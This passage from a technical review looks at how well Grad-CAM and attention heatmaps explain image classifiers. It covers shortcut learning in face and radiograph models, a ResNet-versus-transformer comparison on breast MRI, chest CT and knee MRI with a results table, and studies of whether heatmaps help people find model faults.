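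In one test, a network learned hair colour from photographs in which nearly all the blond people were women and nearly all the others were men. The remaining correlation was 0.96 for a ResNet50, and about 0.90 in a similar test with chest radiographs and sex. As Achara and colleagues added more exceptions to the training data, the correlation fell towards zero for the radiographs and became negative for the faces. The scores, mostly from Grad-CAM, therefore changed with what the networks had learned.

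They also tested whether a simple classifier could predict gender from each network's activations. Its AUC was 0.98 for the audited network and 0.97 for the balanced one, so the test can't show which network relies more on gender.

This approach can reveal patterns that aren't obvious in any single heatmap, but it requires a named attribute, two extra networks and aligned images. It yields a correlation between rankings, so it doesn't replace experiments that change the cue.

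### When the heatmap misses the right place

A heatmap can also miss evidence that a doctor would expect it to highlight. Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues (2025), in *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, compared a 3D ResNet and a transformer on breast MRI, chest CT and knee MRI scans, which are stacks of slices. They made heatmaps with Grad-CAM for the ResNet and from attention weights for the transformer. A radiologist who didn't know which network each map came from rated 50 maps per network for each kind of scan.

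| Scan | ResNet AUC | ResNet maps on the right slice | Transformer AUC | Transformer maps on the right slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI | 0.91 | 23 of 50 | 0.94 | 40 of 50 |
| Chest CT | 0.92 | 14 of 50 | 0.95 | 49 of 50 |
| Knee MRI | 0.69 | 0 of 50 | 0.85 | 47 of 50 |

Of the 150 ResNet maps, 37 highlighted the right slice, compared with 136 of the transformer's. None of the ResNet maps pointed to the core of the lesion, while 57 of the transformer's did.

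The poor maps could be due to the network, the scoring method or both. The ResNet was much worse than the transformer at detecting knee injuries, so it may have relied on the wrong slices. But it was nearly as accurate as the transformer on the breast and chest scans. Grad-CAM may have missed evidence that the ResNet used in those scans, because its maps are coarse and it averages the slopes over the whole feature map. The ResNet could also have used signs outside the lesion.

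The comparison can't separate these explanations because both the network and the scoring method differed. Applying the same removal test to both networks would help. If replacing the lesion's slices with healthy ones sharply lowers the ResNet's score for disease, and replacing other slices doesn't, the Grad-CAM map is wrong about the network. If the score stays the same, the network probably isn't using those slices, unless other slices contain the same evidence.

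The transformer's attention maps need the same check, because attention weights show how much information the network takes from each slice but not how that information affects the diagnosis.

### Whether people find more errors with the scores

Cooke and colleagues' radiologists judged whether the edited radiographs looked real, and Müller-Franzes and colleagues' radiologist judged whether the maps marked the lesion. Neither judgment measures whether influence scores help people find a network's mistakes. A direct test would give some people a network's predictions alone and others the same predictions with heatmaps, then count how many real faults each group found. It should also include networks without faults, because heatmaps could lead people to report shortcuts that aren't there. Clark and colleagues' results suggest these false alarms could be common when an image contains a conspicuous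 but harmless mark.

In 2020 Adebayo and colleagues ran a controlled study in which people used heatmaps to judge whether image classifiers were defective. The participants failed to identify the defective models from the heatmaps and relied mainly on the models' predictions.
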